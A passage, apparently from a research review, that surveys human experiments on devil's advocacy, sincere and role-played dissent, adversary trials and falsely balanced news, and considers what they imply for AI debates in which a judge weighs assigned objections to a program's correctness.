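Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry by giving 25 groups a complicated planning task. They put people of similar cognitive complexity together, meaning roughly the number of distinct angles from which someone tends to see a problem. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but its groups took longer to write their plans.

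One exception is relevant to debates with a weak judge. Devil's advocacy groups whose members were low in complexity wrote worse recommendations than all the other groups, and a few members did more of the talking. A critique, unlike a counter-plan, leaves listeners to work out an alternative themselves, and these groups may have been less able to do that.

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, had groups work on a case either face to face or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an unchallenged expert plan. Groups working by computer also considered more alternatives than those meeting face to face, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. The experiment had no consensus condition,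 so it does not show whether devil's advocacy would have worked better than free discussion.

The strongest results for dialectical inquiry come from business games, in which each group runs a simulated company for several periods. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design with a game instead of the written case. They assigned 16 groups of four undergraduates, who played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers, who played in one day, to dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus or a control condition. Dialectical inquiry groups invested the most in plant and in research and development. Participants preferred both conflict methods to consensus, and Chanin and Simko report that participants found dialectical inquiry exhilarating. With only two groups of managers in each condition, their results could easily be due to chance.

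| Experiment | What the researchers scored | Dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), shop | Simulated profit | Devil's advocacy |
| Cosier (1980) | Decision performance in three contexts | No overall difference |
| Schwenk (1982) | Predictions of a financial ratio | Devil's advocacy |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) | Academics' ratings | Dialectical inquiry, on assumptions |
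| Schweiger and colleagues (1989) | Quality of decisions | No difference |
| Chanin and Simko (1991) | Long-term investment in a game | Dialectical inquiry |
| Stone and colleagues (1994) | Quality of assumptions | Devil's advocacy |
| Valacich and Schwenk (1995) | Quality of the recommendation | Devil's advocacy |

Schwenk pooled the results of these experiments in two meta-analyses. In the first, published in 1989, he concluded that neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry was superior at introducing conflict into strategic decisions. De Dreu and Weingart cite the second, from 1990, for the finding that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. Together, these findings suggest that assigned criticism tends to be better than none, but they leave Cosier's question about the counter-plan largely open. If the counter-plan adds no reliable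 benefit, the critique is preferable because it takes less work.

Thirty years later, the evidence was still mixed. Fjermestad found in 2019 that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The experimental groups were mostly students and lacked the management leadership that played a part in the field studies. The field studies had no comparison groups, which may explain much of the disagreement.

 

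The researchers' loyalties may also have influenced the results. Cosier and Schwenk, who argued for devil's advocacy, mostly found in its favour, while Chanin and Simko, who wanted to improve dialectical inquiry, found in favour of that method.

Simko proposed an improvement to dialectical inquiry called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups each write a plan, swap plans, and then argue for the one the other subgroup wrote. He tested it in a business game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. Both dialectical exchange and ordinary dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus, with little difference between them, and the exchange groups perceived less conflict. People can evidently argue usefully for a plan they did not choose, at least when they have also written one of their own and know the problem well. Social psychologists have more closely studied the separate question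 of whether an objection works better when the objector believes it.

Simko also criticises dialectical inquiry because its counter-plan is usually just the negation of the original plan. The group then debates only that plan and its opposite, and may never consider other possibilities. An AI debate over an open question has the same problem, since both assigned answers may be wrong, but a debate between "correct" and "incorrect" avoids it because those answers cover every possibility.

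### Rated quality and truth

The management researchers used tasks without a right answer because they designed these methods for what Simko calls ill-structured problems, in which people disagree about what the problem is. If a company is losing market share, for example, the cause might be high costs or an unhappy sales force, and a reorganisation that suits one diagnosis would be a mistake under the other. If the company instead wants to minimise the cost of moving goods between known factories and known customers, a standard algorithm can find the best solution without a devil's advocate.

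A panel of academics can judge whether a plan for such a company is well argued and whether its assumptions look plausible, but not whether it would have worked, because no company carried it out. Two groups could recommend opposite strategies and both earn high marks. The contest program differs because the hidden tests would show whether it is correct.

Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *Group-level integrative complexity*, asked groups of four students to write a joint statement on a complex social and political question that had no right answer. They scored the statements on a seven-point scale, where a statement got 1 if it admitted only one point of view, 3 if it accepted several, and 5 or more if it also worked out how they relate. Groups whose members disagreed recognised more points of view, and those that also stopped to sum up the discussion before each new member joined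 scored highest.

That is a sensible way to grade a statement on welfare policy. But it would give "this program fails when the list is empty" a 1, even if it were true, and could give a 5 to a thoughtful account of the program's strengths and weaknesses that missed the bug. A judge that learned to prefer the second answer would be worse at its job.

Chanin and Simko prefer business games because they don't need a panel of judges, but the games don't fully solve the problem of measuring decision quality. In their 1991 experiment, they treated higher spending on plant and research as a sign of better long-term planning, but a company can spend too much on both. Profit and return on investment are better measures because a bad decision can lower them.

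An average rating, even a good one, does not show how many faulty plans and how many sound plans a critique led groups to drop, and the break-even rule requires both numbers. Suppose 100 groups each accept a plan, of which 30 are faulty and 70 sound. A compulsory critique then leads 12 groups to drop a faulty plan and 14 to drop a sound one, so the number that decide correctly falls from 70 to 68. If all 100 groups also examined their assumptions more carefully, a panel that rewards careful reasoning could rate every one of them higher than before. The experiments that used ratings therefore cannot distinguish this outcome from one in which the critique improved decisions.

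A planning group can also use an objection that is only partly right. If a devil's advocate exaggerates the risk of a new factory, the group can build a smaller one. A judge who must accept or reject an answer can't compromise in this way, so an exaggerated objection to a correct program only misleads. The management experiments therefore probably understate the risk of presenting an AI judge with objections made on instruction.

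The early prediction experiments are the best evidence here, because the researchers could compare each prediction with a correct value. Conflicting forecasts did not improve accuracy in 1978, but written critiques led to better predictions than unchallenged plans in 1982. This fits the idea that a judge gains little from hearing that someone disagrees and more from being told what might be wrong. But the students were predicting numbers from a few cues, and the reported results do not separate cases where the expert's plan was sound from cases where it was faulty.

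Researchers have also tried devil's advocacy on group tasks that do have a best answer. *Uncovering hidden profiles* used one such task, the hidden profile, in which each team member holds a clue that nobody else has and the team needs all the clues to find the best option. An objection can help such a team by prompting someone to mention a fact the others lack. Two copies of a model that have read the same program have no such clues to share.

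## Genuine and role-played dissent inside human groups

In the management experiments, researchers either appointed someone to object or wrote the objection themselves, so they did not test whether a sincere objector would have done better. If an objection helps because of its content, it hardly matters who makes it or why. But if it helps because listeners can tell that someone believes it, an assigned objection may help much less.

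The Catholic Church has tried both role-played and genuine dissent. In 1587 it began using a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and in 1983 it dropped the traditional post. When Mother Teresa became a candidate, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), suspects that a real critic led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

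### Identical arguments, with and without a role

Nemeth tested the difference between genuine and role-played dissent by keeping the dissenter's words the same. In her first experiment, begun in 1998, groups of four sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000.

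The experimenters wrote in advance all the messages each participant saw from the other three group members. Two of these supposed members agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as a personal opinion, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

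This is a concern when the judge already leans towards a wrong answer. The break-even rule assumed that an objection makes the judge more likely to reject such an answer. If a role-played objection prompts the judge to think of reasons to keep it, *b* could be negative, and the order to disagree would cause some of the wrongful acceptances it should prevent. The experiment does not show that this happens. Nemeth analysed people's thoughts, not whether they changed their decisions, and the question of how much compensation to award had no correct answer.

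In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked whether it helps if listeners know what the devil's advocate thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and in each group an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same prepared comments. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she had been asked to play devil's advocate, and the group knew she privately agreed with them, knew she believed what she was arguing, or did not know her opinion. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could.

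Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. It made no difference whether the group knew the devil's advocate's opinion, or what that opinion was.

The most revealing comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere. Both held the same view and typed the same words, and the others knew they meant it, but the dissent lost its benefit when the experimenter had requested it. Someone judging only the evidence would have had little reason to treat the two differently, so the effect seems to come from how people respond to someone who is playing a part.

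Nemeth thinks that a role hides the dissenter's courage and conviction, and that people engage less with someone they have no chance of persuading. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she attributed the power of dissent to the dissenter's belief, not to the information. Her own experiment complicates that explanation, because one of the devil's advocates believed what she argued but had not decided on her own to speak up.

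A group still looking for a plan can use more solutions, but a judge deciding whether to accept a program does not need more ideas. Nemeth and colleagues therefore give a good reason to doubt that role-played dissent can replace sincere dissent in creative work, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can expose a bug.

Nemeth makes an exception for one kind of assigned opposition. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, once the staff have decided to buy a stock, someone has to spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. She told Schlitz that this is "about as close as you could get" to having a real dissenter. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that role-played dissent may be weak partly because people usually put little work into it. A designer can ask an AI critic to do far more work than people usually do.

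### Searching for evidence and abandoning a losing course

Nemeth's participants read scripted messages, but two other experiments used real groups and combined real disagreement with devil's advocacy. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

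The researchers looked at what further information the groups sought, because groups tend to look for material that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement prevented this one-sided search more effectively than devil's advocacy did, and the groups' confidence helped to explain why. Three people who agree may feel confident, and appointing one of them to object may do little to change that if they all know they agree.

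An AI judge that can ask questions or run tests must also choose what to look for. If two advocates' agreement makes it confident, it may ask only for evidence that the program works. An assigned objection might broaden the search, but this experiment suggests it would do so less reliably than genuine disagreement.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these answers to form three-person groups that either agreed or disagreed, and appointed a devil's advocate in some groups of each kind. The groups then made a series of decisions.

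Escalation fell in groups that had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This may be because the role gave an existing minority view more time and attention, which it could not do where no such view existed. The order to object seems to have helped most where people already disagreed, which is awkward for a designer whose AI debaters agree. Less escalation is not always better, since a project that has lost money may still be worth finishing.

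### The hidden profile

These experiments did not test whether groups found a right answer. Researchers can test this with the hidden profile task, in which they divide the facts among members so that the best option looks unattractive to each person alone. Members must pool their facts to see why it is best.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. When every member had all the facts, 83% of their groups chose the best option, compared with 18% when the facts were spread among the members. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) attributes such failures to two habits. Groups often settle on a choice by comparing members' initial preferences instead of discussing the facts. When they do discuss facts, they mostly mention ones that everyone already has or that support the speaker's own choice.

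Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but their groups did no better with it. They had tried to create disagreement by giving members facts that favoured different options, but at most 15 of 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they preferred before forming the groups.

Their participants were students who had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good attributes and three bad, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only six attributes per candidate, so A, B and D each appeared to have four good attributes and two bad, and C three of each. In a trial, 87% of students who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's sheet.

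The students memorised their sheets, stated a preference and gave the sheets back. They then joined groups of three, which had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
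| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Even when nobody started with the right answer, groups that disagreed did better, with 12 of 46 succeeding compared with two of 28 groups that agreed. The estimate is imprecise because these numbers are small, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Having one member who was right helped much more, although that member had no more information than the others and could not prove the case alone. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

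Videotapes of the discussions suggest why disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%, and repeated them about twice as often. They also said more about C, even when nobody had preferred it, and this accounted for their greater success. One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members stated their preferences, saw that they all preferred the same candidate, and picked that one.

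Talking for longer is probably not enough, since several earlier studies increased discussion of hidden profiles without improving the decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the discussion also has to become less one-sided. In their study, members of groups that disagreed relied less on facts that everyone knew or that supported their own choice.

In AI debates based on sampled disagreement, two models may give different wrong answers, and their discussion may bring out a third answer that is right. A judge limited to the original two answers could not choose it. In the pilot experiment, a group limited to its members' initial answers would have failed every time they all started out wrong.

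Many real groups cannot recruit a dissenter for each decision, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues hope to find a substitute. They accept that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions, but point out that the improvement might come from the structure these methods give a discussion rather than from the dissent. They also cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in which a norm of critical discussion improved decisions on hidden profiles. A rough equivalent for AI advocates would be to tell both copies to examine the program critically, without telling either what to conclude.

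### AI systems as devil's advocates

People often make poor devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research showing that they can struggle to argue for things they do not believe, and that their groups may come to dislike them. An AI system can take over the role without hurting any member's standing in the group.

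*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 48 people in Korea, split into 12 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior earned a bonus. In online chats, the groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bolder one. Each group did one task without AI and one with an AI system that posted a gentle counterargument about every eight messages.

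With the AI system present, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55. Participants' sense that they could safely disagree rose only from 5.38 to 5.65, a rise that could be due to chance. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not measure whether people made better decisions. One senior reported finding the AI system useful as a trigger at first but tending to ignore it as the discussion went on.

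In a separate paper, *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed but did not test a design in which a junior sends objections privately to the AI system, which rewords them and posts them as its own. The junior could then disagree without the seniors knowing who had objected, or even that anyone in the group had.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had one discussion without AI and one with it. The AI discussion included either AI counterarguments alone or AI counterarguments mixed with the junior member's reworded messages. Only the junior member knew about the private channel.

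| Average score for juniors (1–7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | With reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was supposed to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe with it than with no AI system. Several had expected their opinions to carry more weight coming from the AI system, but then saw the seniors ignore those opinions. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

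This is nearly the reverse of Nemeth's experiment. She assigned a role to someone who already believed the argument, whereas the private channel passed on a person's objection without naming the person. In both cases, listeners seem to have paid less attention to the argument than they might have otherwise. The comparison is loose, because the juniors' opinions came partly from their instructions, and the private-channel experiment did not measure how persuasive the same messages would have been under the juniors' own names.

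About 80% of the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences. The AI counterarguments made juniors more satisfied without clearly giving them more influence. The juniors' safety scores with AI counterarguments have the same average and spread in both papers, so the two probably share participants. This weakens the results as independent support for the 2025 experiment.

Han and Martelaro come closer to separating an objection's content from the act of objecting. They asked 45 design students, working alone, to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students simply reflected on their work, others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and a third set faced an AI agent that used the same framework to attack their proposals.

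Students who used the written steps and students who faced the agent both reconsidered their designs more, and made more improvements to them, than students who only reflected. Much of the benefit therefore came without a live opponent. The agent did raise more conflicting perspectives than the written steps, and students who faced it came up with more ideas and discarded more. Since there was no single correct design, the experiment cannot show whether they discarded the right ideas.

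Han and Martelaro report that Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave an AI devil's advocate to groups making risk predictions and found that it could make the groups' decisions more accurate under the right conditions.

The largest of these experiments used a hidden profile. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, recruited 414 people online and divided them into 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each person saw six attributes for each candidate, four that the whole group saw and two that no one else in the group did. A group succeeded if all three members voted for the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings.

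In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate by suggesting another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. One model scored how useful each option would be from 0 to 100, and a second model wrote a message if the highest score was above 70. The facilitator either wrote to each member privately or addressed the whole group. It was not given the candidates' ratings or told which candidate was best.

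Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) succeeded, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) for each version of the facilitator. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

These groups did make better decisions, but the experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Every group that received objections was also eligible for summaries and prompts, and nearly everyone saw a summary. The AI-assisted groups also sent almost 60% more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Since success required a unanimous vote, some of the improvement may have come from better coordination.

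The members probably disagreed from the start, because each person's information pointed to a different candidate. As in Greitemeyer and colleagues' experiment, the devil's advocate had a real disagreement to work with. Córdova and colleagues show that a facilitator who doesn't know the right answer can help people find it, but the people in their groups had the missing facts.

### Which explanations could apply to AI advocates

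Disagreement helps groups with hidden-profile tasks because it brings out facts that only one member knows. This benefit could carry over to AI advocates that have read different documents or run different tests, but not to two copies of the same AI that have read the same program.

Ordering such copies to object could still make them discuss more of the program. If both answer "correct" and stop, they are like the group that chose its pilot without mentioning a single fact. An ordered objection would at least give the judge some details, which can be useful even if nobody believes the objection. Han and Martelaro's written steps similarly directed people's attention without using an opponent.

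Reduced pressure to conform is less likely to carry over to AI debate. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time, and that one challenger can free the others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. A judge outside the debate has no fellow jurors to conform to. Two agreeing advocates might still sway the judge because there are two of them, and one advocate might defer to the other. A designer can guard against deference without instructing anyone to object, by collecting each advocate's answer before it sees the other's.

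Conviction is harder to carry over to AI debate. A person who disagrees with a group risks its goodwill, so speaking up is a sign that they mean it. An AI advocate takes no such risk, and a human judge may discount its arguments, as some of the seniors did. The nearest equivalent is a critic that can choose whether to object and loses reward when it objects to a right answer, because it also takes a risk by objecting. An AI judge may not react to role-play as people do, and none of these experiments tested one.

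People tend to argue better for what they believe, which normally gives sincere dissenters an advantage. Nemeth's scripts also removed that advantage. Debates in which AI advocates write their own arguments for assigned sides are a better test of whether models, too, argue better for what they believe.

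## Human judges and audiences who hear two assigned sides

Jurors and newspaper readers, like an AI judge, form an opinion after hearing other people argue. Courtroom experiments from the 1970s suggest that hearing two opposed speakers helps them resist their first impressions. Later experiments on news reports suggest that it also makes settled questions seem open.

### First impressions in a mock trial

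In the adversary procedure of English and American courts, each party calls its own witnesses and tries to win, while the judge or jury mostly listens. In the investigator-led procedure common in continental Europe, the judge reads the case file beforehand and does most of the questioning. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, points out that this judge forms a theory of the case early and may be more receptive to answers that fit it. A judge who mostly listens can stay undecided longer.

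Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested part of this idea in a 1972 experiment, which Damaska described and criticised three years later. College students judged a man who had responded violently to an assault in a tavern. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that he had acted in lawful self-defence and half suggesting that he had not. In the adversary version, a "prosecutor" read the damaging statements and a "defence counsel" read the favourable ones. In the other version, one person read all 50, still in two blocks. The researchers had led half the students to expect that the defendant was guilty.

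Students who didn't expect the man to be guilty reached similar verdicts either way, but those who did were more likely to find him guilty when one person presented everything than in the adversary version. The difference was greatest when they had heard only the damaging facts. Students who heard those facts in the adversary version better resisted their first impression, perhaps because the label "prosecution" reminded them that they were hearing half of the case.

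Damaska objects that the experiment left out the main feature of the investigator-led procedure, a judge who asks the questions. In both versions, the students listened passively to facts they were supposed to accept, so the experiment was closer to a test of closing arguments. His objection matters less for AI debate, where judges are often just as passive.

Two of Damaska's other criticisms matter more. Nobody had established whether the defendant's response was lawful, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. The facts were also perfectly balanced, so a prior expectation could tip the verdict more easily than usual. The experiment therefore shows that two opposed speakers weaken a first impression, but not that they make verdicts more accurate. If an AI judge leans towards accepting a program, an objection that a debater was told to make might weaken that leaning whether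 or not the program works.

Opposition can also damage good evidence. Damaska quotes Judge Frankel's remark that cross-examination is "equally lethal for heroes and villains", since a skilled questioner can make a reliable witness look unreliable. To find out which procedure helps judges get the facts right more often, Damaska proposed filming a staged crime and having people who had watched the film testify at mock trials. Researchers could then compare each judge's findings with the film.

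### Advocates with the facts against them

Supporters of the adversary procedure also claim that partisan lawyers uncover more evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this claim in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a very similar case. The students had five chances to buy facts with points, with each purchase taking more points than the last, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

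Half of the students were partisans, who expected to earn more if their client won. The researchers told the others to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled how many of the facts each student gathered would support the client.

When only a quarter of the facts helped their client, partisan lawyers bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two kinds of lawyer did not reliably differ in how many they bought. Pairs of partisans did not give the judge more distinct facts than pairs of neutral lawyers did.

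Partisan lawyers did give the judge a different selection of facts, because they reported almost nothing that hurt their client. The table shows the share of facts that favoured one client, first among those the lawyers found and then among those they gave the judge.

| Facts found | Two neutral lawyers | Client's lawyer partisan, the other neutral | Two opposed partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% favourable | about 25% | 33% | 36% |
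| 50% favourable | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% favourable | about 75% | 88% | 64% |

When two lawyers argued opposite sides, the judge saw an accurate balance of evidence only if the evidence was evenly split. Otherwise the weaker side looked stronger than it was, because its lawyer kept searching for favourable facts after the other lawyer had stopped. When the evidence favoured one side by three to one, the judge saw a lead of less than two to one.

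Lind and colleagues see some value in this distortion. The first facts that lawyers find may be unrepresentative, and extra effort by the losing side then helps to correct the judge's impression. But if those facts are representative, the extra effort will lead the judge to underestimate the stronger case.

An AI advocate that has to attack a correct program is like the lawyer with bad facts. In the economic theory of advocates, extra searching is the main benefit of paying for opposition, and the experiment supports this for the losing side. In a debate, the extra searching may raise *a* as well as *b*. The effect on the balance could also be larger than in the experiment, because the law students could not make up facts. The experiment included no verdicts, so it does not show whether a judge would have allowed for the slant.

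The middle column shows the risk of giving only one advocate a stake in the outcome. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the facts always shifted towards the partisan's client, even when they had started out balanced. A critic that gains only from rejections could bias the transcript in the same way if it faced a writer that honestly reports its program's strengths and weaknesses.

Taking a side may also change what an advocate believes. Partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that damaged their own case than those who faced a neutral lawyer, and Lind and colleagues suspect that the partisans mistook some of these facts for helpful ones. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggested that playing an adversarial role shifts lawyers' own view of a case towards the side they represent. If AI advocates shift too, that is another reason to record their own answers before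 assigning sides.

### One expert on each side

Journalists often quote someone on each side of a dispute so that readers can judge for themselves. When nearly all experts agree, critics call this false balance. Telling one AI debater to argue against an answer that both debaters accept is similar, because the audience sees one speaker for and one against, however opinion is actually divided.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two presented only one side, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. That perception statistically explained the link between reading the balanced article and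 lower certainty.

In a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, reported in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), the balanced article also made readers less likely to plan to vaccinate their future children.

These readers may have inferred from the article that experts disagreed. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ruled out that explanation by giving everyone the exact count of expert opinions. In three studies with between 184 and 281 participants, people saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

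Reading the two excerpts made people worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was modest. Average estimates for the good films fell by between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and the loss of accuracy was statistically significant in only one of the three studies. People had the most trouble telling the films apart in the study that made them rate each excerpt before estimating the score, so a judge that must examine every argument closely might be more prone to this distortion than a casual reader.

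Koehler then showed 393 people the views of a panel of leading economists on one of four questions. On one question, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. Some participants saw just the percentages, while others also read a comment from an economist on each side. On the questions where the panel largely agreed, the paired comments made people perceive less agreement and doubt that there was enough of it to guide government policy. The comments made little difference where the panel was divided.

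The order of the comments affected how people rated the agreement as a basis for policy. Those who read the supporter first gave it an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87 for those who read the opponent first. A designer who assigns a debater to object could therefore also influence the judge by choosing who speaks first.

Koehler asked people what the experts thought, not what was true, and the comments were only a sentence or two long. The distortion is therefore most relevant to a judge that cannot follow the code and has to rely on what each debater seems to believe.

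### Telling the judge where the objection came from

Even a judge that knows an objection was compulsory may find it hard to ignore that someone objected. Koehler's participants were in a similar position. They knew how many experts each side had and that one comment came from each side, but they still did not discount the minority comment enough. Koehler cites a 1980 experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They thought worse of prison guards in general, even though they knew the interviewers had picked him for being unusually cruel.

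A plain statement of the majority view seems to work better. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of expert agreement, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimate, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the expert view.

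In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) compared a statement of scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. They divided 714 Americans into five groups, four of which read an article that gave equal space to mainstream and contrarian climate scientists. Before the article, one group read that studies had found 97% agreement among scientists, another read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, and a third read both messages.

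| What people read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Warning about staged debates, then article | 70.0% |
| Statement of 97% agreement, then article | 86.1% |
| Both messages, then article | 83.9% |

The warning returned estimates to about what they would have been without the article, while the statement raised them well above that level. Adding the warning to the statement did not raise them further. The statement's large effect is unsurprising, because it had just given people the number they needed. The statement had a much weaker effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming, and that effect could have been due to chance.

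Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) measured attitudes instead of perceived agreement in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. In three experiments, 887 people, mostly students, watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters and three opponents of the vaccine, or five supporters and one opponent. In the second and third experiments, some viewers first read a general explanation of false balance.

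In both experiments, that explanation slightly reduced the damage to viewers' intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. It reduced the damage to their general attitude only in the second. Viewers were not told whether the coming discussion was an example of false balance, so a more specific explanation might have helped more. A supporter's reply to the opponent's claims helped considerably more than the explanation did.

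The five-to-one panel did not reliably help, even when all six guests spoke. This was so even though about four in five viewers could recall the numbers. Viewers may have seen the line-up as the producers' choice rather than a count of opinion. If AI judges react similarly, adding advocates for the agreed answer would be a poor substitute for telling the judge how often such answers are right.

That information could change a judge's verdict. Suppose 10% of agreed answers are wrong, and an objection is twice as likely to look convincing when the answer is wrong as when it is right. After a convincing objection, a judge that knows the 10% figure should put the chance that the answer is wrong at 18%, and still accept it. A judge that takes the staged debate as a sign that the answer is as likely to be wrong as right starts at 50%, rises to 67% and rejects the answer.

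Telling the judge only that both advocates privately agreed would be riskier, because the judge might treat two copies of one model as if they were scientists who had studied the question independently. If a designer can measure how often agreed answers are wrong, that error rate already accounts for the errors the copies share.

The experiments on vaccines and climate change also leave out cases in which the majority is wrong. They count any movement away from the expert view as harm, so they can detect when an objection leads people to reject a true claim, but not when it keeps them from accepting a false one. *Confirmation bias* used questions on which the AI system was right 75% of the time, and told people that it was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the system was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The system was right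 three times as often as it was wrong, so a drop in accuracy a third as large on the questions it got right would cancel the gain.

A warning could do similar harm. Cook and colleagues' warning lowered trust in the contrarian scientists, which was useful because those scientists were wrong. An AI judge that learns to distrust objections that debaters were ordered to make may also dismiss the one that correctly identifies a bug. In Nemeth's first experiment, people who knew that a dissenter was only playing a role thought of more reasons to keep their own opinion.

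None of these news experiments told the audience that an objector had been ordered to object and privately agreed with the other side. Koehler suggested drawing readers' attention to the journalist's deliberate choice of experts who disagree, but did not test this. A direct test for AI debate would show judges the same transcripts with and without a note that the objection was compulsory, and count their mistakes separately for right and wrong answers. A third version could also tell judges how often agreed answers are wrong, to see whether they use that number or, like Koehler's readers, are still swayed by the staged disagreement.

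## AI debates with assigned sides

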